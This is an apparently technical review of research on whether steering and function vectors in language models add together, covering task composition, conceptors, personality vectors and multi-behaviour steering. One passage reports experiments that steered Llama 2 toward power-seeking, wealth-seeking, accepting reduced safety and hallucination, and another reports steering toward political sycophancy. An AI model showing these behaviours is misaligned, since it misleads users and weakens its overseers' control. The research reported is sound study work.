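The composed vector beat the extracted one on seven tasks, though by only 0.01 on plurals. On three tasks it also beat a prompt with ten examples. The most striking result was on capitals, where the composed vector scored 0.60, the extracted vector 0.15 and the prompt 0.32. French was the exception, with scores of 0.06, 0.16 and 0.45 respectively.

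The success on capitals is evidence that the four vectors don't form an exact parallelogram. If they did, the composed vector would equal the extracted vector, and the two would score the same. Perhaps GPT-J performs the compound task too poorly for its examples to yield a good vector, while the three simpler tasks yield cleaner ones. But good performance on a task doesn't guarantee a good vector. On past tenses, GPT-J scored 0.89 with examples, but neither vector scored above 0.29.

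Todd and colleagues don't report how the Last-Copy and First-Capital vectors each score on the compound task alone. If the First-Capital vector sometimes produced the capital of the wrong country, it would get some answers right by accident. Such accidents could hardly explain a score of 0.60, but they might explain some of the lowest scores.

An appendix repeats the test on two Llama 2 models:

| Task on the last word | 13B, extracted | 13B, composed | 70B, extracted | 70B, composed |
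|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Capitalize | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Capitalize first letter | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Country to capital | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| English to French | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Present to past tense | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Singular to plural | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Product to company | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

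The advantage on capitals reversed in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the composed vector scored half as much as the extracted one. In the largest model, the two vectors' scores never differed by more than 0.08, as one would expect if the four vectors nearly formed a parallelogram. Scores on French remained poor in that model, at 0.17 compared with 0.84 with ten examples. The extracted vector did no better, so the problem there seems to be function vectors for French rather than addition.

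Todd and colleagues conjecture that composition works because one mechanism selects a word from the context and another transforms it, and each vector can trigger one of them. This is plausible, since attention heads move information between tokens, while the vector that Merullo and colleagues found for turning countries into capitals came from feed-forward layers. But every compound task in the tables pairs a selection with a transformation, so the results don't show whether two transformations would combine less well.

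### Which task comes first?

Lists also avoid the problem of which task to do first. If a list of five countries ends with France, choosing the last country and then naming its capital gives Paris, and so does naming all five capitals and then choosing the last.

Two task vectors have the same sum in either order, but the order of steps can change the result of a compound task. For example, adding ten to 699 and then doubling gives 1418, while doubling first gives 1408. The sum of a vector for adding ten and one for doubling therefore cannot give the right answer for both orders when added to the same prompt at the same layer.

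This objection applies to fewer tasks than one might think. Khandelwal and Pavlick assembled 18 two-step tasks, which fall into three groups:

- In nine, only one order makes sense. One can find a book's author and then the author's birth year, but not the other way around.
- In five, both orders give the same answer, as when a model finds a word's opposite and translates it.
- In four, the orders give different answers. Three of these are arithmetic. In the fourth, dropping the last letter of "responsible" and reversing the rest gives "lbisnopser", but reversing first gives "elbisnopse".

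One reply to the objection is that the network's layers could impose an order. If layers 10 to 14 respond to the vector for adding ten and layers 15 to 20 respond to the vector for doubling, then u + v yields 1418. A sum could then produce a true composition, in which the model doubles the result of adding ten.

However, if this reply is right, the model determines the order and the user cannot choose it. To get 1408, the user would need something other than u + v, such as different strengths or layers for the two vectors, or separate vectors for "double first" and "double second". The user could also steer with one vector, let the model write down the intermediate number, and then steer with the other. All of these might work, but each adds information about order that the plain sum lacks.

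### Do models compute the intermediate step?

The reply also depends on the model working through compound tasks in steps. The decoding results from Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models do this only for some tasks. Across all their examples, the signal for an intermediate answer was usually either strong or nearly absent.

They also tested whether the model uses the intermediate answer. Suppose the model is finding the Spanish for the opposite of "big", and a researcher copies in an activation from a run where it was finding the German for the opposite of "hot". If that activation holds the intermediate answer "cold", later layers should translate it into Spanish and produce "frío". In such experiments, the original answer became much less likely, and the counterparts of both "frío" and the German "kalt" became more likely. The increase for the German word means the copied activation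 held either the finished German answer or something like a function vector for German.

Arithmetic gave a different result. Khandelwal and Pavlick copied activations from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double". This mainly made the model give the answer to "add 10, then double", which suggests the activations already held the finished answer. If so, a vector for doubling might have no intermediate sum to act on.

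Even without steering, models often fail to combine steps they can do separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick measure this with the compositionality gap, the share of compound questions a model gets wrong among those where it can do every step. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Averaged over four tasks, it fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version. It was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which can reason in text before answering.

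The sum of two vectors could fail to trigger the compound task even if each vector triggered its own task perfectly. The fairest benchmark is the model's score when it is given examples of the compound task, and Todd and colleagues report that score.

### Adding two transformations

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of transformations in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*. Instead of extracting vectors from attention heads, they used ten input-output pairs per task to train a vector at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B to make the model answer correctly. Penalties pushed the vector's entries toward zero to keep it from overfitting the ten examples. The vectors for single tasks scored 0.80 on French translation, 0.62 on German translation, 0.51 on opposites and 0.35 on synonyms.

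They then added pairs of vectors and compared each sum with a new vector trained on ten examples of the compound task:

| Compound task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the compound task |
|---|---|---|
| French for the opposite | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| German for the opposite | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| French for a synonym | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| German for a synonym | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The synonym scores look better but are weaker evidence. A word and its synonym often have the same translation, as "big" and "large" can both become "grand" in French, so the French vector alone might do well on French synonyms. That would explain why the sum scored 0.64 when the synonym vector scored only 0.35 on its own task. Nguyen and colleagues don't report scores for the single vectors on the compound tasks.

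Opposites are a better test because translating the original word gives the wrong answer. On opposites, the sums reached 59% and 43% of the trained vectors' scores, so two transformations can combine at least some of the time. These scores count only exact matches with the expected word. When GPT-4 judged whether each answer was acceptable, the sum scored 0.73 for French opposites but still only 0.31 for German ones. Neither test measures the effect of order, because finding the opposite and translating should give the same answer in either order.

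### Composing tasks or mixing them

A sum of two task vectors might also make the model alternate between the tasks. For the input "hot", composing "give the opposite" with "translate into French" gives "froid". A mixture of the two tasks gives "cold" on some runs and "chaud" on others. Dong and colleagues distinguish this kind of situation, which researchers call task superposition, from tasks in which every input has a single right answer. (It is unrelated to the superposition of features.)

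Exactly additive effects on the logits can produce either result. Suppose all three words start with a logit of 0:

| Word | Change from the opposites vector | Change from the French vector | Both, if the effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| chaud | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| froid, if the vectors affect meaning and language in general | +5 | +5 | 10 |
| froid, if each vector mainly favors its own task's answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |

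If the opposites vector favors words that mean "cold" in any language, and the French vector favors French words of any meaning, "froid" gets 99% of the probability. If each vector mainly favors the answer to its own task, "froid" gets 2%, and "cold" and "chaud" get 49% each. The interaction term is zero for every logit in both cases, but the summed vectors perform the compound task only in the first.

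Arithmetic has no such division into meaning and language. For the input 699, a vector for adding ten favors 709 and one for doubling favors 1398. Neither should particularly favor 1418, the result of adding ten and then doubling. If their effects on the logits simply added, the model would answer 709 or 1398, so the vectors would have to interact to produce 1418.

A mixture of the two tasks and a failed intervention both score zero when a test counts only the compound answer as correct. The scores from Todd and colleagues and from Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't show how many of the answers marked wrong were correct for one of the two tasks.

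### Addition compared with conceptors

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) replaces the steering vector with a matrix called a conceptor, which describes the directions in which a task's activations vary as well as their average. Multiplying an activation by the conceptor keeps its components along directions typical of the task and shrinks the others.

To combine two tasks, they used an operation called AND:

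C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged. In a single direction, if both conceptors keep 90% of the activation, the combination keeps 82%. If one keeps 90% and the other 10%, the combination keeps just under 10%, whereas an average would keep 50%. AND therefore resembles an intersection of the two tasks, much as multiplying word vectors resembles an intersection of their features.

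On three compound tasks in GPT-J, conceptors combined with AND were more accurate than averaged steering vectors. For French opposites, they were even more accurate than a steering vector made from examples of the compound task. Averaging is a fair substitute for addition here because the average of two vectors is half their sum, and Postmus and Abreu tuned the steering strength.

But the steering vectors were weak because each was the raw average activation for a task, which includes the part shared by all activations. Postmus and Abreu found that subtracting a general average raised the accuracy of additive steering on capitals from 32% to 64%, but they didn't use this correction for the compound tasks. Conceptors were also more accurate than additive steering on single tasks, such as opposites (52% against 21%). Their lead on compound tasks may come entirely from better steering toward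 each task, rather than from how AND combines them.

Conceptors don't solve the problem of order either. Swapping C₁ and C₂ in the formula doesn't change the result, so AND, like addition, can't encode the order of the tasks. The result of multiplying by one conceptor and then the other would generally depend on the order, but Postmus and Abreu didn't test this.

### The rank-one limit

Dong and colleagues studied task vectors in a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Its prompts contain example pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each y is an unknown matrix W times x. From these examples, the model in effect estimates W as a multiple of

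y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and applies the estimate to a new x. Dong and colleagues proved that the training loss has critical points, places where its slope is zero, at which the arrow tokens hold weighted sums of the examples. Small models that they trained closely matched this structure.

In this model, a task vector injected into a new prompt acts as a single example (a, b), where a is a weighted sum of the original inputs and b is a sum of the outputs with the same weights. The estimate of W becomes baᵀ, so the prediction for x is b × (a·x). Because baᵀ has rank one, every prediction is a multiple of b.

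Such a matrix fails on most two-way mappings, in which x must become y and y must become x. All the matrix's outputs lie on one line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice must return x, so c² = 1, and y can only be x or −x.

The formula can also be extended to sums, which Dong and colleagues don't consider. Suppose the vector for task f acts as the example (a_f, b_f), and the one for task g acts as (a_g, b_g). Their sum then acts as one example, (a_f + a_g, b_f + b_g), and the estimate of W becomes

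b_f a_fᵀ + b_g a_gᵀ + b_g a_fᵀ + b_f a_gᵀ

The first two terms are the separate tasks. The third takes an input suited to f and gives the output of g, as doing f and then g would. The fourth does the same for the opposite order. All four terms have equal weight, so the sum doesn't favor either order. The sum still has rank one. Two separate examples in the prompt would contribute only the first two terms, giving a mixture of the tasks.

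Dong and colleagues tested the prediction about two-way mappings on Llama-7B, with examples in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b". The table gives the accuracy of task vectors made from ten examples, except in the last column:

| Pair of tasks | First direction | Reverse direction | Both directions | Both directions, examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
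| "go" and "going" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

With the task vector for uppercase or lowercase, the model usually gave the right letter but in a random case. The French result is weaker evidence, because the model struggled even when its prompt included the examples. As the theory predicts, the model could still copy a letter (y = x) and give opposites (roughly y = −x), with accuracies of 0.98 and 0.73.

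Still, the theorem cannot literally describe Llama-7B. If every answer were a multiple of one vector, a task vector could not turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, but it does so 91% of the time. The model has already learned the alphabet, so the task vector only has to specify what to do with it. A simpler explanation for the two-way failures may be that the task vector blends "make uppercase" with "make lowercase" and loses the information about when each applies. Adding two task vectors would have the same problem.

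Putting a task vector at every arrow in a four-example prompt, instead of only at the last arrow, raised Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way mappings from 70% to 73%. The vectors all came from the same task, so the experiment didn't test a combination of different tasks.

### What a strong function vector changes

The function vectors that work can be far larger than anything the model produces naturally. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the effective vector for past tenses in a Qwen model was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations for correct and shuffled examples. For Spanish translation in a Llama model, it was 26 times as long. The argument that small pushes approximately add doesn't apply to vectors this large, so it gives no reason to expect two of them to add. Todd and colleagues didn't scale their function vectors up, so their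 sums may have been less extreme.

A strong vector for the wrong task can help too. In Qwen, the past-tense vector produced 54% of the improvement from copying in activations from a correct prompt at every later layer. Three other directions of the same length, including another task's function vector, produced 61% to 67%, while a random direction produced 18%. In Llama, only the right task's vector had a large effect. So when a sum succeeds in a model like Qwen, researchers should check whether an unrelated function vector of equal length would have helped as much as the second task's vector.

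The function vectors also had to stay in the residual stream for much of the computation. Subtracting one a few layers after adding it removed its effect on the task, so the model had not yet stored the task in a form that would persist without the vector. If the model performs two tasks in sequence, the second vector may have to remain alongside the first until later layers use it.

In the same work's state-tracking task, part of the state depends on the order of the moves. Editing the directions that store this part led to the intended next state in 80% of cases. A function vector did so in 64% of cases, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in those directions. It could therefore produce the right answer without directly writing the state that the next move acts on. In a compound task, a first vector that works this way might leave no intermediate result for the second to use.

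## Do summed behavior vectors produce both behaviors?

Behaviors should be easier to combine than tasks. A reply can be both cheerful and in French without either property acting on the result of the other, so order doesn't matter. Several studies report success, but most show only that both behaviors became more common, and few report the numbers needed to check whether the effects add.

### Ten personality vectors

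*PERSONA* uses the Big Five, a standard model of personality whose dimensions are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers made a vector for each end of each dimension, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion. For each trait, a larger model wrote 40 questions likely to bring it out and five pairs of system prompts, one calling for the trait and the other discouraging it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then answered half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The vector is the difference in mean activations between replies with and without the trait.

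The researchers tested on the other 20 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 100. They steered at layer 20, where the intended trait averaged 71 at strength 1, compared with 51 to 57 at the four other layers they tried.

The scaling test used a personality questionnaire with each item rewritten as a scenario, such as preparing for a job interview. GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's replies from 1 to 5. For most traits, the correlation between vector strength and rating was above 0.9 across strengths from −1 to 2. The vector for "dependable" was an exception, probably because the model was already very dependable.

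But a correlation above 0.9 is weak evidence that scores rise linearly with strength. The careless vector's scores at the four strengths were 0.7, 2.8, 83.8 and 96.2 on the 0-to-100 scale. Their correlation with strength is 0.93, even though most of the increase came between the second and third strengths.

The scaling test is also a test of addition, because doubling a vector is the same as adding it to itself. The interaction term is then f(h+2v) − 2f(h+v) + f(h), which gives these results for five of the ten vectors:

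| Vector | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Addition predicts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 164.8 | −68.6 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 124.6 | −26.9 |
| Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 | 113.5 | −17.4 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 62.1 | +0.3 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | 78.2 | +18.6 |

In the first three rows, adding the effects gives a predicted score above 100, the top of the scale, so the measured score must fall short. That limit cannot explain the result for the nervous vector, whose second unit of strength had a larger effect than the first. Only the solitary vector was close to additive.

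### Two personality traits at once

The researchers then added different vectors together. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised the questionnaire scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. However, each scenario tests a single trait, so the two scores come from different replies and don't show how often one reply was both outgoing and compassionate.

A second experiment held the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the strength of the compassionate vector. Raising the compassionate vector from 0 to 1 increased agreeableness from 91.0 to 96.2 and barely changed extraversion (85.0 to 85.6). Results were similar at five neighboring layers. *PERSONA* presents this as evidence that the two vectors act independently.

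But the outgoing vector was present throughout, so the experiment lacks two of the four conditions. The single-vector test supplies them for agreeableness. The compassionate vector alone raised agreeableness by 5.1 points, from 90.8 to 95.9, compared with 5.2 points when the outgoing vector was present, so the interaction is only 0.1. At strength −1, agreeableness fell by 19.0 points without the outgoing vector and by 5.7 with it, so the interaction is 13.3. The interaction for extraversion is unknown because *PERSONA* doesn't report how the compassionate vector alone affects that trait.

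The carelessness scores for the inventive and nervous vectors, discussed earlier, come from a third experiment, which also measured the two intended traits in all four conditions:

| Vectors added, each at strength 1 | Inventive score | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
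| Addition predicts | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Interaction | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The interactions for the two intended traits are 1% to 2% of the summed effects, which is good evidence that the effects are additive for this pair. *PERSONA* gives no margins of error here, but in the outgoing and compassionate experiment they were about 1 to 1.6 points per score at layer 20. An interaction combines four scores, so if their errors are independent, its margin is about twice that of a single score. A true interaction of 2 points could go unnoticed.

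The pair was also an easy test of addition, because each vector changed the other's intended trait by only 0.2 points. Addition therefore predicts almost the same score for each intended trait as its own vector produces alone. Carelessness is the only trait that both vectors raised, and most of the increase came from the nervous vector.

Other pairs overlap much more, although *PERSONA* describes the ten vectors as approximately orthogonal. The cosine is 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and 0.60 between nervous and careless. Adding the nervous and careless vectors would be a harder test, but the predicted carelessness score is too close to the top of the scale for the test to show much. The careless vector alone brings carelessness to 83.8, and the nervous vector alone at strength 2 adds 15.4, so addition predicts 99.2.

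GPT-4.1-mini seems to judge single traits reasonably well. Three human experts rated 200 replies, and their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.91. But each reply came from steering with one vector, so this check doesn't show whether the judge can separate two traits in the same reply. For example, a nervous tone might make a careful reply seem careless.

*PERSONA* also tests larger sums. Before each of 800 replies in role-playing conversations, the model set a strength for each of the five dimensions, and the researchers added the weighted sum of the vectors to its activations. A judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. Sums of several vectors can therefore be useful, but it is unclear how much each vector contributed because the sums weren't compared with the best single vector.

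The main limitation is the small number of pairs. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 trait vectors in Qwen3-8B and found that some combined badly.

### Removing and adding many features

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* provides broader evidence of additive effects, although most of it comes from removing parts of an activation. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active features at one token and one layer, removed random subsets of them, and measured how the model's behavior changed. They used 256 subsets to estimate each feature's separate effect, then used those estimates to predict the results for 128 others.

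Across six behaviors in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the sum of the features' separate effects predicted the order of new subsets of features nearly correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding an interaction term for each pair of features raised the correlation to 0.996.

The result depended on which directions the researchers used. They replaced the 16 features with mixtures of those features that covered the same directions and had the same total. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, this raised the share of variation that separate effects did not explain from 2% to 12% on a typical prompt. The original features were more additive than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. Vectors that each represent a single feature may therefore combine better than vectors that mix several.

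Steering was less additive than removal. When the researchers combined features as steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the sum of the separate effects had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the measured combined effect. Adding interaction terms for pairs of features raised it to 0.78. The tasks differ, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but the size of the changes may partly explain why steering was less additive. In the removal experiments, removing half of each feature instead of all of it made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings.

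### An output language plus another behavior

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* tests fewer behaviors on larger models, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It uses difference-of-means vectors for nine output languages, conciseness and reduced refusal.

To score the combination of language and conciseness, the researchers measured the share of replies in the right language, the replies' relevance to the question, and how much shorter they were than unsteered replies. They averaged each measure over all replies, then took the harmonic mean of the three averages because one low score reduces it more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

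Averaging each measure separately hides whether the behaviors occur together. If half the replies were full-length and in French, and the other half were very short and in English, both behaviors would score close to 0.5 even though no reply had both. High scores on every measure imply some overlap, so the results are evidence that the behaviors can occur together, but the paper doesn't test whether their effects are additive.

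Adding the language and reduced-refusal vectors beat an explicit prompt in every model, and so did adding all three vectors. Adding the language and conciseness vectors generally did worse than the prompt. This doesn't show that those two vectors combine less well, because the comparison depends on how well prompting works. Models readily shorten their replies when asked, but they often keep refusing when told not to, so the prompt for language and conciseness was harder to beat.

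Measuring length in tokens creates another difficulty. Suppose an answer takes 100 tokens in English and 150 in Korean, and the conciseness vector halves the length in any language. The reply is then 50 tokens long with the conciseness vector alone and 75 with the Korean vector added. If the two effects on length added, it would be 100 tokens long, so the interaction is −25. On a logarithmic scale, the effects add exactly. The conciseness score also falls from 0.50 to 0.25, even though the conciseness vector works equally well in both languages.

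Short replies can also be poor. The paper lists a very short German answer to a question about vaccines and herd immunity as a success, but the answer contains grammatical errors and never mentions herd immunity.

The two vectors in each pair were also added at different layers. The researchers added the language vector early and the other vector closer to the middle, because that was where each worked best on its own. Skip connections carry the language vector forward, so the later activation contains both. But the layers in between respond only to the language vector and change the activation before the second vector is added. The experiment therefore tests whether two interventions work together, not whether one summed vector produces both behaviors. In the three-vector test, the conciseness and reduced-refusal vectors shared a layer, but the researchers didn't test that pair without a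 language vector.

They suggest that steering vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine. Cosine similarities between the three kinds of vector were close to zero, except for a slight positive value between language and conciseness in later layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, combining the language and reduced-refusal vectors did worse than using the language vector alone only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector in late layers.

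The researchers present this as a conjecture, and their evidence is limited to a few kinds of pair, which also differ in how easily prompting produces them and how the researchers scored them. The overlap between language and conciseness was larger for languages that need more tokens, so it may partly reflect length. Even when two vectors are perpendicular, their effects may not be additive.

### Two trained vectors in one sum

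Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, added two vectors at the same layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained each vector so that adding it made replies with a behavior more likely and replies with the opposite behavior less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. They tested two sums, power-seeking + wealth-seeking and reduced safety + hallucination, where "reduced safety" means accepting changes that make the model less helpful, harmless and honest. GPT-4 rated how strongly the steered replies showed each behavior, from 1 to 4.

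| Behavior | Unsteered | Its own vector | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Reduced safety | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

Every behavior scored higher with the sum than with its own vector alone. Cao and colleagues call this synergy, but you can't tell from the table whether the effects add. Adding the wealth vector to the power-seeking vector raised the power-seeking score by another 0.29. If the wealth vector alone also raises that score by 0.29, the effects add exactly, but if it has no effect alone, the interaction is +0.29. The paper doesn't report the power-seeking score with the wealth vector alone, or the corresponding score for the other three behaviors.

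The summed vector also steers the model more strongly because it is longer. If two vectors have equal length, their sum is 1.41 times as long as either when they are perpendicular, and longer still when they point in similar directions. The power vector alone at strength 1.41 might also have scored 2.67. Cao and colleagues give an example that partly controls for this. Asked whether it would accumulate wealth, the model with the wealth vector at strength 2 talked only about profits, while the model with both vectors at strength 1 also mentioned influence. This is encouraging, but it is only one example.

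### Adjusting each vector's strength

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues made vectors for simple instructions, such as answering in lowercase or as a bulleted list. Each vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on requests with and without the instruction. In Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, they combined a format vector with one for short replies, and the lowercase vector with one for avoiding a particular word. Each pair improved compliance with both of its instructions.

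This result shows, at most, that both instructions can succeed together, because the study scored them separately and didn't test whether their effects add. The study also put the vectors into different layers, because earlier work had found that merging several vectors into one mostly failed.

For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues don't use a fixed strength. With û as the steering vector scaled to length 1, they add

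(z̄ − h·û) × û

where z̄ is the average value of h·û for requests that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 10 and the current value is 2, the method adds 8. If another vector has already raised the value to 5, it adds only 5. The method therefore avoids counting a shared component twice, as a plain sum would. But it also means that one vector can change the strength of the other, so the combined intervention is not a fixed sum.

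In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) adjust the steering strength at every token. They steered Mistral 7B toward Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese while also steering it toward informality or a safety-related property. Their vectors change the output of every attention head in every layer.

For each token, they compare the model's predictions without steering, p, and with steering at strength 2, q. The strength they apply is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, up to a maximum of 2:

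α = min(Σ p log(p/q), 2)

They calculate it only over each prediction's most likely tokens. Suppose the unsteered model gives 90% to an English word and 10% to a French one, and steering reverses these probabilities. The strength is then 1.76. A few French words later, the unsteered model might give 95% to a French word and the steered model 99%, so the strength falls to 0.04.

The steering strength did fall sharply after the first few tokens, but steering only the first token was not enough. When the researchers tried this with Italian, the model began an answer about two types of desert with "Due", the Italian word for "two", and continued in English with "to the arid climate".

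Both properties appeared strongly under combined steering, whereas prompting with worked examples mostly produced the right language but not the other property. Adjusting the steering strength usually gave the best balance between steering and fluency, but constant strengths also worked well. Fluency was measured indirectly, by how well the steered model predicted replies that the model had given when prompted with examples, so the steered replies themselves weren't assessed for fluency. Scalena and colleagues thus provide evidence that steering can produce both properties together in one model, but they didn't test whether the effects are additive.

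### A four-condition test

A stronger test would use the same prompts in all four conditions (neither vector, each vector alone, and both together) and score both behaviors in each. This would give eight averages in total and one interaction term for each behavior. *PERSONA* does this for one pair of behaviors. Cao and colleagues' table is missing only each vector's effect on the behavior the other vector targets.

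Scores with summed vectors need to be compared with scores when neither vector is added, because the model may already show one of the traits. Zeng and colleagues count a pair as successful if both traits score at least 50 out of 100 and neither falls more than 20 points below its score with its own vector alone. A trait that the model shows without steering can meet this standard even if its vector does nothing. In *PERSONA*, for example, calmness scored 96.1 without steering.

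The test should also measure how often both behaviors appear in the same coherent reply. Suppose 60% of replies are in French and 50% are one sentence long. If the two behaviors were independent, 30% of replies would have both. If only 10% did, the behaviors would tend to exclude each other, which the separate averages would not show. Yan and colleagues made a similar comparison for recommended movies and found that movies matching two stereotypes at once were no more common than would be expected if the stereotypes were independent.

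The test needs controls with the same length as u + v to separate the effect of adding a second behavior from the effect of adding a longer vector. One control adds u alone, scaled to the length of u + v, and another does the same with v. If the scaled French vector produces as many short French replies as the sum does, the brevity vector is unnecessary. If another control replaces v with a random vector, the sum of u and the random vector should also have the length of u + v.

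With more than two vectors, testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute. Ten vectors have 1,024 possible combinations, but a statistical model with a baseline, ten separate effects and 45 pair interactions has only 56 parameters. Researchers could fit this model to some of the combinations and test its predictions on the rest, as they have done with sparse autoencoder features. The ten vectors should include some that overlap or affect the same behavior, since those pairs are most likely to interact.

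## Why does a sum sometimes produce neither behavior?

An early attempt to combine several behavior vectors by adding them mostly failed. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) merged vectors for five behaviors into one and used it to steer Llama 2 7B Chat. The behaviors were agreeableness, anti-immigration views, myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), political sycophancy and wealth-seeking. Each test question had two answers, and the score was the share of the model's answers that matched the behavior.

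They first searched for the best layers and strengths for each vector, separately for adding and subtracting it. They then tested eight merged vectors, which were sums or means, weighted by the best strengths or unweighted, and added or subtracted. At layer 15, only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. No merged vector had much effect on wealth-seeking. Anti-immigration scores generally fell when they added a merged vector and rose when they subtracted one, the reverse of what they intended. Some merged vectors made the model give the same answer to almost every question.

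A model that always answers "A" scores 50%, because "A" is the matching answer to half of the questions. Van der Weij and colleagues flagged a result as a collapse only if more than 95% of the answers were the same, so a score that moves toward 50% could come from a partly broken model. This can't fully explain the anti-immigration result, because scores moving in opposite directions can't both be approaching 50%.

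### Four ways to fail

A sum can fail in at least four ways, and different tests can help identify the cause:

| Outcome | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One behavior wins | One vector is much longer, or the two partly oppose each other | Make the vectors equally long, then vary the ratio of their strengths |
| Both behaviors weaken | The vectors cancel, or averaging has diluted them | Measure their cosine, then restore the strengths that worked alone |
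| A third behavior appears | The vectors share a component, which adds up | Score the third behavior with each vector alone, then remove the shared component |
| The text breaks down | The total vector is too long | Shorten the sum, and separately try a random vector of the same length |

An unreliable vector can cause any of these outcomes, so every test also needs scores for each vector alone on the same prompts. Normalization inside the model also weakens vectors, but at moderate strengths it weakens them much less than averaging does.

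A third behavior can appear even when the vectors are perpendicular, so a cosine of zero between them doesn't rule it out. Suppose activations have one entry for the length of a reply and one for its formality. An "expert" vector of (1, 1) makes replies longer and more formal, and a "concise" vector of (−1, 1) makes them shorter and more formal. Their sum is (0, 2), so replies keep their usual length, but the increase in formality is twice what either vector produces alone.

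### What averaging does

The mean of n perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 1/√n. It contains only 1/n of each vector, because averaging divides every vector by n. The next table also shows what happens if a researcher stretches the mean back to length 1, or adds all the vectors at full strength:

| Number of vectors | Length of the mean | Strength of each vector in the mean | Strength of each after stretching | Length of the full sum |
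|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 4.47 |

Averaging two vectors of strength 1 leaves each at 0.5. If each behavior appears only when its own vector has a strength of at least 0.6, neither appears, even if the vectors don't interfere with each other. Rescaling the mean to length 1 raises each strength to 0.71, so both behaviors appear. With five vectors, rescaling raises each strength only to 0.45, which is still too weak. Half of the merged vectors that van der Weij and colleagues tested were means of five. At layer 15, these five-vector means gave most behaviors a fifth or less of the strength that had worked best alone, and none more than two-fifths.

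Averaging works better when all the vectors represent the same concept. *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors* describes a test with three vectors meant to make GPT-2 XL talk about weddings. Adding all three, each at a third of its full strength, produced more wedding-related text than any one of them at full strength, as judged by GPT-3. Averaging keeps what the three vectors have in common at full strength and partly cancels their differences.

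### Eight hundred perpendicular vectors for code

A 2024 experiment found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that each make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model, write code. The experiment started with a vector of length 7 that made the model reply in Python. New vectors were then trained at layer 8 to produce the same activations at layer 16 as the original did, and each had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

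Perpendicular vectors can have almost the same effect, because later layers can turn very different inputs into similar activations. A cosine of zero is therefore no evidence that two vectors control different behaviors, and it doesn't guarantee that their effects add. A later check found high cosines at layer 16 between activations steered with different code vectors, and low ones with random vectors.

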